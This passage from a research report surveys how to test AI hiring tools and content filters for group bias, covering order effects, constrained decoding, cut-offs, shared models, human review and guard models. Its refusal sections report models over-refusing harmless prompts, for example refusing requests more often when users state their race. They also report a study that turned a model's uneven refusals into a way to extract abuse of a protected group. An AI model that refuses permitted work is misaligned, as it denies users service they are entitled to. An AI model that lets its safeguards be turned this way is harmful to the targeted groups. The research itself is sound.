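They conclude that forced choice produced a spurious gap. Part of their evidence is that every version with an added passage, including one without ethnic cues, beat the résumé without a passage in 59% to 65% of forced choices. These figures are close to the Singapore win rates and point to the same preference for a fuller résumé. However, a product that must pick one of two finalists cannot return a tie, so the gap would be real for its applicants, whatever its cause.

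The same study found almost no gap between minority and Anglo applicants in the other formats. When asked for a yes or no, most models shortlisted every applicant, so no gap could appear. Average scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The Singapore study counted top scores instead of averaging all scores, and a tiny difference can decide who comes top or who passes a high cut-off.

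A tester comparing formats should therefore convert their outputs to the same outcome. For example, the tester can use each format to select ten of the same 100 applicants, by highest score, most wins or best rank, breaking ties at random. The gaps in selection rates are then comparable across formats.

### Asking for a rationale first

In the Singapore study, rationale prompting asked the model for two or three sentences of explanation before its verdict or score. Average disparity rose by 0.007 in the comparison and 0.009 in scoring. But in the comparison, disparity rose in nine models and fell in nine, and in scoring, it rose in ten and fell in eight. Neither increases nor decreases were significantly more common in either task, and the confidence intervals with and without a rationale overlapped widely. The study is therefore better evidence that rationales are an unreliable remedy than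 that they increase bias.

In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, by contrast, a short rationale removed most of the racial gap, perhaps because it also made the models more lenient. In a comparison, a rationale can't reduce the gap by making the model more lenient, because only one candidate can win.

If a recruiter will read the rationale, it is also an outcome to measure. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fair explanations as a separate requirement from fair decisions. It cites earlier work in which career advice differed between groups in hedging, politeness and negative wording. Two applicants could both get a "yes", but with a confident explanation for one and a doubtful explanation for the other.

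If developers need a rationale only for their records, they can ask the model for it after the verdict. The model writes its answer in order, so a rationale that follows the verdict can't change it. A tester can compare all three versions (no rationale, rationale first, rationale last) on the same matched pairs.

### The order of the candidates

Models often favour a candidate because of where the CV appears in the prompt. In Rozado's experiment, they chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that position. If the woman had always come first, the order alone would have produced an apparent 27-percentage-point advantage for women.

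The remedy is to swap the names or the positions and average the results. For résumés X and Y, the full set of prompts is:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X with a woman's name | Y with a man's name |
| 2 | X with a man's name | Y with a woman's name |
| 3 | Y with a woman's name | X with a man's name |
| 4 | Y with a man's name | X with a woman's name |

In prompts 1 and 2 together, each gender appears once in each position and once on each résumé, so neither position nor résumé can produce a gender gap by itself. Prompts 3 and 4 also separate the effect of position from the effect of résumé quality. Labels need to be balanced in the same way. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time.

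The position a model favours can depend on the quality of the candidates. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) sorted résumés for four professions into four levels of quality and had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) choose between résumés from the same level. The models tended to choose the first candidate among the best résumés and the second among weaker ones. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. The researchers deliberately used closely matched résumés, so order would probably matter less in an ordinary pool of applicants.

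The layout of the prompt may matter too. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the models had to choose one, reversing the order of the two summaries changed which one they preferred in 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight settings, the models more often preferred the summary next to the article, whether the article came before or after the summaries. If models judge résumés the same way, moving the job description from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift the advantage from the first candidate to the second.

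Swapping the order of the candidates can fail to reveal a preference at temperature zero, as Yin and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. Suppose a model values candidate a at 5 and candidate b at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, each candidate wins when listed first (a by 5.2 to 5.1, b by 5.3 to 5), so the average over both orders is an even split. Now suppose that a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value. When listed first, a now wins 62.5% of the time and b wins 87.5%. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

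Running the comparison many times at a higher temperature can therefore reveal a group preference that the swap hides. The tester should still report the result at the product's own temperature, because that is the result applicants get. The tester should also check how the product orders candidates. If it lists them alphabetically by surname, an advantage for the first position could become an advantage for ethnic groups whose names come early in the alphabet.

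Letting the model declare two candidates equal reduces order effects but doesn't eliminate them. Zarei and colleagues combined an "equal" option with separate judgements on each criterion, which cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Yin and colleagues also tried a tie option, but order effects remained. Order also matters outside hiring and text evaluation. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had models choose between policy proposals as simulated voters (*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, 2026). Swapping the order of the proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices.

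Rankings are harder to balance. Three candidates can appear in six orders, and Yin and colleagues tested all six when the task was to choose one candidate from three. GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle candidate at three of the four levels of quality. Ten candidates can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. A practical alternative to testing them all is to start from a random order and move whichever candidate is first to the end, nine times in total, so that each candidate appears once in each position. Repeating this from several random orders also varies who appears next to whom.

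### Extracting facts for a fixed rule

A product can also take the decision away from the model. The model fills in a form with facts from the application, and an ordinary program applies a written rule to them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested this approach as part of a framework called ICE-GUARD. In their lending example, the form includes these fields:

| Field | Possible values | Points |
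|---|---|---|
| Credit | good, fair or poor | 2 for good |
| Employment | stable or unstable | 1 for stable |
| Debt relative to income | low, medium or high | 1 for low |

The program approves the loan if the total is at least 2. The applicant's name isn't on the form, so it can affect the decision only by changing what the model writes in a field, which the form doesn't prevent. For example, an applicant with good credit, unstable employment and medium debt gets exactly 2 points. If a different name leads the model to write "fair" for credit, the total falls to 0 and the program rejects the application.

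The benchmark has 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and healthcare. Each case has two versions that differ in a feature that shouldn't matter. A third of the cases change a demographic cue, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". Another third change the prestige of a source, and the rest change the wording, such as "95% survived" to "5% died". The table gives the flip rate over all three kinds of change, when the model decided directly and when it only filled in the form:

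| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The rate fell in seven of the nine models, stayed the same in Claude Opus 4.6 and rose in GPT-5.2. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently.

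These results are weak evidence about demographic bias. When the models decided directly, demographic changes flipped only 2.2% of decisions on average. To estimate noise, the researchers made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of those decisions flipped. The demographic flip rate for direct decisions was within this baseline in all ten fields, so the fixed rule had little demographic effect to remove. Changes in prestige and wording flipped 5.8% and 5.0% of decisions, and the reductions in the table combine all three kinds of change. A low flip rate also doesn't rule out a consistent gap between groups.

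The samples are also small. Each model decided about 300 cases directly, so GPT-5.2's 3.7% is only about 11 flips, and its increase is barely larger than chance would explain. The rates with the fixed rule come from 300 to 1,500 cases per model, so the two columns don't always cover the same cases. The researchers also revised the extraction instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and report a cumulative reduction of 78%, but this revision cut the flips only from five to four.

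Invented cases may also understate the effect. When GPT-5.2 decided directly, changing the demographics flipped its decision in 7.5% of 200 cases built from real criminal records. The 95% interval is 4.6% to 12.0%, so this too could be noise.

Extraction seems most promising where the form asks for facts that someone can check. With the fixed rule, no hiring decision flipped in the pooled results, whereas changes in wording still flipped 16.3% of education decisions. But the hiring form also included "role fit", a judgement where bias could enter. A tester should compare every field between the two versions of each matched pair. If changing the name changes "role fit" but not years of experience, the tester has found where the name influences the result.

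The rule itself needs a test on real applicants. A rule that rewards uninterrupted employment, for example, may reject parents more often. Matched pairs with the same work history can't reveal this, because the rule treats identical forms identically.

### Forcing a valid format

Software that reads a model's answer needs it in an exact form, such as one of two labels. *Constrained decoding* guarantees this by blocking, at each step, every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that cannot lead to a valid answer. Restricting the model to the remaining tokens can change which answer is most likely.

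Suppose a hiring tool allows only "Interview" and "Strong reject". Without the constraint, a model would answer as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No |
| Strong reject | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes |
| Interview | 0.40 | Yes |

Of the two valid answers, "Interview" has 87% of the combined probability (0.40 / 0.46). But the software blocks tokens one at a time. It allows "Strong" as a first token because the other valid answer, "Strong reject", begins with it, and the model writes "Strong" 60% of the time. The software then blocks "candidate", leaving only "reject". As a result, the applicant is rejected 60% of the time, mostly in cases where the model would otherwise have written "Strong candidate".

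This could also widen a gap between groups. Imagine that another applicant's name lowers the probability of "Strong" from 0.6 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. "Interview" would make up 91% of valid answers, compared with 87% for the first applicant. With the constraint, the interview rates are 50% and 40%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 10.

In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the same distortion in product recommendations. In their example, a request for soccer shoes produces "soccer gloves" more often than the better match "used soccer shoes", because "soccer shoes" isn't in the catalogue. They prove that the distortion can be large when the model puts most of its probability on invalid answers. They correct it by discarding some constrained answers and trying again. In the hiring example,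 the software would restore the 87% by always keeping "Interview" and keeping "Strong reject" only 10% of the time, since only a tenth of the probability after "Strong" was on a valid token.

Other work finds that constraints are harmless or even useful. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared six tools for constrained decoding in *JSONSchemaBench* and found that constraints improved accuracy on the tasks they tested by up to 4%. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that constraints do no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. These results are about overall answer quality, so they don't rule out a shift in who gets an interview. Listing the allowed labels in the prompt should at least reduce the problem, because the model will then put little probability on anything else.

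No measurement of this effect by demographic group has turned up so far. A tester with access to token probabilities can measure it by recording, for each half of a matched pair, how much probability the model gives to valid answers before the constraint applies. If that share is close to 100% for both groups, the constraint can hardly change the result. Otherwise, the tester should run the pairs with and without the constraint and compare the gaps between groups. The unconstrained run also shows how often the model refuses to answer. A constraint that allows only verdicts would turn those refusals into decisions about applicants.

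## Following scores through cut-offs, reviewers and many employers

Once a model has produced a valid score, the employer's cut-off determines who gets an interview. Rozado found that CVs with women's names were rated only 0.09 standard deviations higher. Whether testers should ignore a gap this small, as most would, depends on how many applicants the employer wants to interview.

Suppose a tool's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in two groups, and group A's average is 0.1 standard deviations above group B's. If the cut-off lies t standard deviations above A's average, then

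share of A admitted = 1 − Φ(t) and share of B admitted = 1 − Φ(t + 0.1)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Three cut-offs give these results:

| Share of A admitted | t | Share of B admitted | Outcome gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 8.4% | 1.6 points | 0.84 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.76% | 0.24 points | 0.76 |

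The same model passes the four-fifths rule at the first two cut-offs and fails at the third. It fails when the employer admits fewer than about 3.7% of group A. The outcome gap shrinks as the impact ratio gets worse, so a vendor could truthfully report whichever figure looks better.

Comparing average scores can miss the problem. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but group B's standard deviation is 5% smaller. The impact ratio is 1.00 at a cut-off that half of group A passes, but falls to 0.72 at a cut-off that only 1% of group A passes. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so testers should keep the raw scores and recalculate the ratio at every cut-off that employers use.

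### Pooled results and single jobs

An impact ratio calculated over many jobs can hide failures in individual ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as planning and risk-taking. For each employer, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to recognise applicants who resemble the employer's current staff. A score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

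Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants after correction for multiple tests. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. The researchers note that a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

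Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 did, so they expect they missed some failures. They also warn that the official example calculation for New York City's law on hiring software appears to merge data from different employers, which would hide such results.

### Rejection by every employer

People usually apply for several jobs, and a shared model can reject the same person each time. In the example with a 50% cut-off, an employer rejects 50% of group A and 54% of group B. If ten employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.10% (0.5¹⁰) for someone in A and 0.21% (0.54¹⁰) for someone in B. If all ten use the same model, prompt and cut-off on the same résumé, and the model's output doesn't vary randomly, the first rejection guarantees the other nine, so the chances rise to 50% and 54%. Sharing the model reduces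 the relative difference between the groups but raises the absolute difference from 0.1 to 4 percentage points.

The pymetrics records lie between these extremes. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, a rough calculation puts that share at about 3%. In rare cases the cause was a shared model, since 42 models served more than one company. More often, different models scored the same game results, which the vendor stored and reused for 330 days.

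Bommasani and colleagues also had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, applicants had to apply to 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

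Correlated rejection is not necessarily a mistake, because some people may be a poor fit for every job they apply for. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality. They compared their data with an experiment that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies, where rejections were close to independent. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree.

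Applicants are less likely to be rejected by every employer if the employers use different language models, but many still are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all employers shared one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 employers and a mix of models, about 20% got none. Independent rankings would exclude only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

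In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the harm of exclusion. If ten employers have ten jobs to fill, ten people get them even if the employers share a model, because the second employer hires the first one's runner-up. A shared model therefore changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer fills one job, and found that applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher when all the employers shared a single model.

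The argument works best for employers who go down a ranking until they fill their vacancies. Under a fixed cut-off, a rejected applicant doesn't move up when someone else takes another job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen does little for someone who still doesn't get the job. Exclusion rates therefore measure who gets considered better than they predict unemployment. The argument also leaves open which groups a shared model excludes, which Hedden and Raghavan accept depends on the model's biases.

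### Shared age bias in ten language models

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured exclusion by group. It tested ten downloadable models from different providers, each before and after post-training. Each model read a vacancy and two short profiles and chose whom to interview. One profile came in eight versions, with names that suggested race and gender and a graduation year that suggested the candidate was either 35 or younger or 45 or older. The researchers built 760 pairs of profiles across 76 occupations and ran each version of each pair 20 times, with each profile first in half the runs, for 121,600 choices per model.

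The study counts the applicant in the varied profile as *systemically excluded* if at least nine of the ten models chose that profile in fewer than half of their runs. If each model were equally likely to favour either profile, this would happen about 1% of the time (11 / 1,024) if the models were independent, and about half the time if they always agreed. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

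To find out why, the researchers calculated two correlations for each pair of models. The first is between how often each model chose each applicant, averaged over the eight versions, which largely reflects qualifications. The second is between how the models' choices shifted when race, gender or age changed. Post-training raised the first correlation by 0.377 on average and the second by 0.092. Most of the extra exclusion therefore seems to come from agreement about who is better qualified, which employers would want.

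Age accounts for most of the difference between groups. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten models disfavoured older applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and in eight of them post-training had shifted the bias against older applicants. In Olmo 3, the age penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages barely changed it.

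Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10:

| Result | Choice between two | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rates across the eight groups, before post-training | 2.9% to 8.3% | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Exclusion rates across the eight groups, after post-training | 12.2% to 21.7% | 47% to 55% |
| Change in bias against older applicants | 3.6 percentage points | 0.075 rating points |
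| Increase in correlation between models' biases | 0.092 | 0.117 |

The overall exclusion rates in the two formats are hard to compare. One applicant in each pair has to win, but any number of applicants can get a low rating, so the 47% to 55% range for ratings depends heavily on which ratings count as a rejection. The spread between the most and least excluded groups is similar, at 9.5 points for pairs and 8 for ratings, and age separates the groups in both formats. In the pairwise version, post-training widened the spread from 5.4 points to 9.5 but lowered the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from 2.9 to 1.8. The example with ten employers has the same pattern.

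The study is better evidence of a shared age bias than of how many people every employer would reject. All ten models compared a given applicant with the same rival, while real employers have different pools of applicants. The models also received the same short prompt, with lists of skills instead of full résumés. Employers using different prompts might agree less.

### Human review as a setting

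Many employers have a person make the final decision, but that person may repeat the model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 online participants. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés, then choose three of the men to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a participant chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

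Participants first worked without recommendations, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real models, and reversed it for some participants. The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which participants chose more White than non-White candidates, with the rate at which the recommendations favoured White candidates in brackets:

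| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Only White candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without recommendations, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, their choices reproduced that bias almost exactly. They resisted only slightly when the recommendations were completely one-sided. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was significant.

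These results probably overstate how far recruiters would follow a model. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation, and most had little hiring experience. Participants might have disagreed more if the model had rejected a stronger candidate.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters can partly correct a model. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for searching by hand. Human review can reduce a gap or pass it on, so testers have to measure which happens in each product.

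Asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for that measurement. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. Most said they made the decisions themselves, but one said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved, and another saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter removed. Recruiters also used AI to write job criteria, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews. Hardly anyone read the interview transcripts afterwards, so a reviewer who overrules the model's recommendation may still be relying on its summary.

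The interviews come from a small, self-selected sample and can't show how often this changes a decision, but they suggest that reviewers may add biases of their own. Several recruiters distrusted résumés that looked polished by AI and relied more on gut instinct and cultural fit.

### Recording the path from score to decision

For each job, a tester should record both the cut-off and the share of each group it selects. A cut-off of 80 may select half of one applicant pool and 1% of another, so the cut-off alone doesn't show how selective the tool is.

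The vendor should report how many employers use the same model, and whether they also share a prompt and a cut-off. The true number of employers may be higher than the vendor's count, because competing products may run on the same provider's model. If the vendor can link applications from the same person, the tester can compare the share of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to with the share expected if employers decided independently.

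Testers also need to know how often reviewers overrule the model, in which direction and for which group. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. If reviewers see only the selected applicants and reject 10% of each group, 270 and 216 remain, and the ratio is still 0.80. If they reject 10% of A but 20% of B, the ratio falls to 0.71. If they reject 10% of each group but also read the applications the tool rejected and accept 5% of those, the ratio rises to 0.83.

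If reviewers rarely overrule the model, its recommendations may be good, or the reviewers may not be checking them. To find out which, the employer can hide the recommendation for a random sample of applications and compare reviewers' decisions on that sample, including the gap between groups, with their decisions on the rest.

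## Testing refusals and safety filters

A product can also disadvantage a group by not answering. In post-training, a model learns to write a *refusal*, such as "I can't help with that", in place of some answers. A *safety filter* is a separate classifier or rule that checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks or changes it. Users may see the same message in both cases, but a deployer can often adjust or replace a filter, while a learned refusal is part of the model.

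Many filters give a text a risk score and compare it with a fixed threshold. OpenAI's Moderation API and Azure Content Safety are examples, according to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025). Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and naming a certain group adds 0.1 to the score. The filter then blocks harmless texts that would have scored between 0.7 and 0.8 without the name. Other filters, called *guard models*, are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B (*ExpGuard*, 2026).

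Refusals and safety filters can fail a group in two ways. They can block harmless requests that mention the group, such as a question about Muslim burial customs, or let through abuse of the group while blocking the same abuse of other groups. Lowering a filter's blocking threshold reduces missed abuse but blocks more harmless text, so a test needs both harmless and harmful prompts.

### Requests for abuse of different groups

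Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models protect some groups from abuse more than others. They inserted each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why members of the group shouldn't hold important jobs in tech firms. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini twice, once with its safety filter off and once with it set to block only high-risk text.

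All three models refused more often for some groups than for others:

| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans (in the top three for every model) | Americans, Canadians, French |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexuals |

The exception was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not significant. Adding a transgender identity to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate substantially.

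The researchers also sorted answers into full refusals, partial refusals (the model complied but added a disclaimer) and compliance. After a keyword search picked out the obvious refusals, the models sorted their own answers. Human checks showed that this method was reliable for full refusals but poor for the other two types. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models. Among requests that a model refused for every group, refusals were longer on average when the target was men.

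Some of these differences may be defensible, because an insult to a persecuted minority may do more harm than the same insult to the French. Uneven refusals can also weaken the protection of the groups that models refuse to attack. Llama would write abuse of one group, and in a follow-up test the researchers exploited this to obtain abuse of a group it had refused to attack. Annotators judged about 90% of 500 attempts successful, although the resulting text was sometimes milder than the original.

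The Gemini runs are a rare comparison of one model with its filter on and off. With the filter on, the overall mix of refusals and compliance hardly changed, but the type of answer seemed to depend more on the group. For all four attributes, the chi-square statistic, which measures how strongly the type of answer varied with the group, was 1.9 to 2.6 times as large with the filter on. This is weak evidence that the filter caused the difference, because the number of requests that Gemini refused for all 21 nationalities fell from 446 to 303 with the filter on, and an added filter should not reduce refusals. The researchers ran each setting only once, so random variation or the sorting of answers may have affected both results.

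### Raw refusal rates and the toxicity adjustment

Khorramrouz and Levy used identical requests for every group. Many benchmarks instead contain different prompts about each group, and some groups appear more often in toxic ones. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of prompts | 80% | 20% |
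| Raw refusal rate | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% |
| Adjusted refusal rate | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5% | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5% |

The raw rates suggest a gap of 27 points, although the model treats both groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless)

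P(toxic) and P(harmless) are the shares of toxic and harmless prompts in the whole benchmark, here half each. The researchers also report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which measures how far the mix of prompts distorts the raw rate. One of their tables describes a positive value as over-protection, but in the example the difference is +13.5 points for A and −13.5 for B even though the two groups are treated equally. A tester who wants to compare groups should therefore compare the adjusted rates.

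Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models with downloadable weights on four benchmarks. For comparisons between groups they mainly used ToxiGen, which has about 250,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic, and the mix of toxic and harmless statements is similar for each group, so adjusting for it moved refusal rates by at most 1.2 percentage points in the detailed results. The adjustment can't correct for differences within the toxic or harmless statements, such as one group's harmless statements touching on more sensitive subjects. Matched prompts avoid both these differences and differences in the mix.

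Across the 21 models, those that refused more harmless prompts were hardly any less likely to give harmful answers to toxic ones (r = −0.03). On the OR-Bench benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of toxic ones.

Models also refused some harmless prompts that mentioned a group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. The older Llama 3 8B refused a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish.

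The paper's detailed results give little support to its conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6% and 5.7% of those about the other groups. Neither disability group was clearly the least protected in any other model. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate of harmful answers was lowest for prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and highest for those about Jewish people (0.59%).

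These differences are also no larger than the disagreement between the two models that graded the answers. One rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as harmful, and the other rated 1.12%. The graders agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts, so those results are more reliable.

Separate filters provide better evidence for the concern about disability. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they missed implicit hate speech, which avoids naming its target, especially when aimed at disabled or LGBTQIA+ people. A test should therefore include attacks that never name the group.

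### Stated identity and dialect

Refusals may also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently to a user who states an identity than to one who only sounds like a member of a group. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each.

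In three conditions, the user began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." In two others, the user gave no such description, but the instruction contained features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control used Standard English without a description. Qwen never refused, and Gemma's refusal rates were:

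| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no description | 4.5% |
| User states he is White | 20.7% |
| User states he is Black | 28.9% |
| User states he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no description | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no description | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that safety mechanisms react to explicit identity words and that dialect bypasses them. It included no separate filter, and only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals declined the request. In the rest, Gemma mostly asked for the full prompt or more context, which is a reasonable reaction to an unfinished sentence. Of the 38 that declined, 15 were for the White user, the most for any user, and 7 were for the Black user.

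Most of the increase in refusals appeared whenever users described themselves at all. Stating that the user was White raised the refusal rate by 16 points, and no condition gave the user's occupation without their race. AAVE prompts were refused slightly more often than Standard English prompts without a self-description, so AAVE "bypassed" refusals only in comparison with prompts that included one. Singlish did lower the rate below that of the control, but the study used only one wording for each dialect and kept the sentence to complete in Standard English.

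The 8-point gap between the Black and the White user is harder to dismiss, because only one word differed. It shows that a stated race can change how often Gemma completes a task. The cause may have nothing to do with safety training, but users who have to ask again because of their stated race still get worse service.

Answer quality differed very little. Haq and Saldías measured how close each answer was to the Wikipedia text, on a scale where most answers scored around 0.9. Answers to users who said they were Black or Singaporean scored just under 0.01 lower than answers to users who said they were White. When the prompts were in AAVE, the answers scored only 0.003 lower, and when they were in Singlish, the answers scored 0.007 higher. A friendly closing line such as "Good luck with your sales work" could lower the score without making the answer less accurate. Answers to dialect prompts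 also had a slightly more negative tone.

A better test would add a description that states only the occupation, pair each stated identity with each dialect, and use complete questions. If refusals rose with the identity word in every dialect, the explanation that explicit identity words trigger refusals would be more convincing.

### Guard models and commercial filters

There is more evidence that identity words affect the decisions of actual filters. The services in *Lost in Moderation* relied heavily on such words and often blocked harmless text that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective service flagged 87 hateful and 508 non-hateful texts about gay people.

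Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited three open guard models on sentences from the web. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each one flagged as unsafe:

| Guard model | Transgender / cisgender mentions | Mentions of women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 / 21.5 | 30.1 / 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 / 33.0 | 43.3 / 31.3 |
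| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 / 43.6 | 56.5 / 42.1 |

These raw rates come from different sentences for each group, and every sentence had already triggered at least one filter that developers use to clean training data. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of them, so the guard model may have reacted to sexual content rather than the nationality. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four language models classify identical sentences about seven groups, and most of the gaps between groups in wrongly flagged text disappeared.

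In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged. This doesn't mean that 91% of the flags were errors, because the annotators were deciding what to remove from training data, not what an assistant should say, and the researchers had oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed.

The audit shows that the choice of guard model matters. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other much more than either did with Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe. A deployer who lets controversial text through would block fewer sentences, and the gaps between groups could also change.

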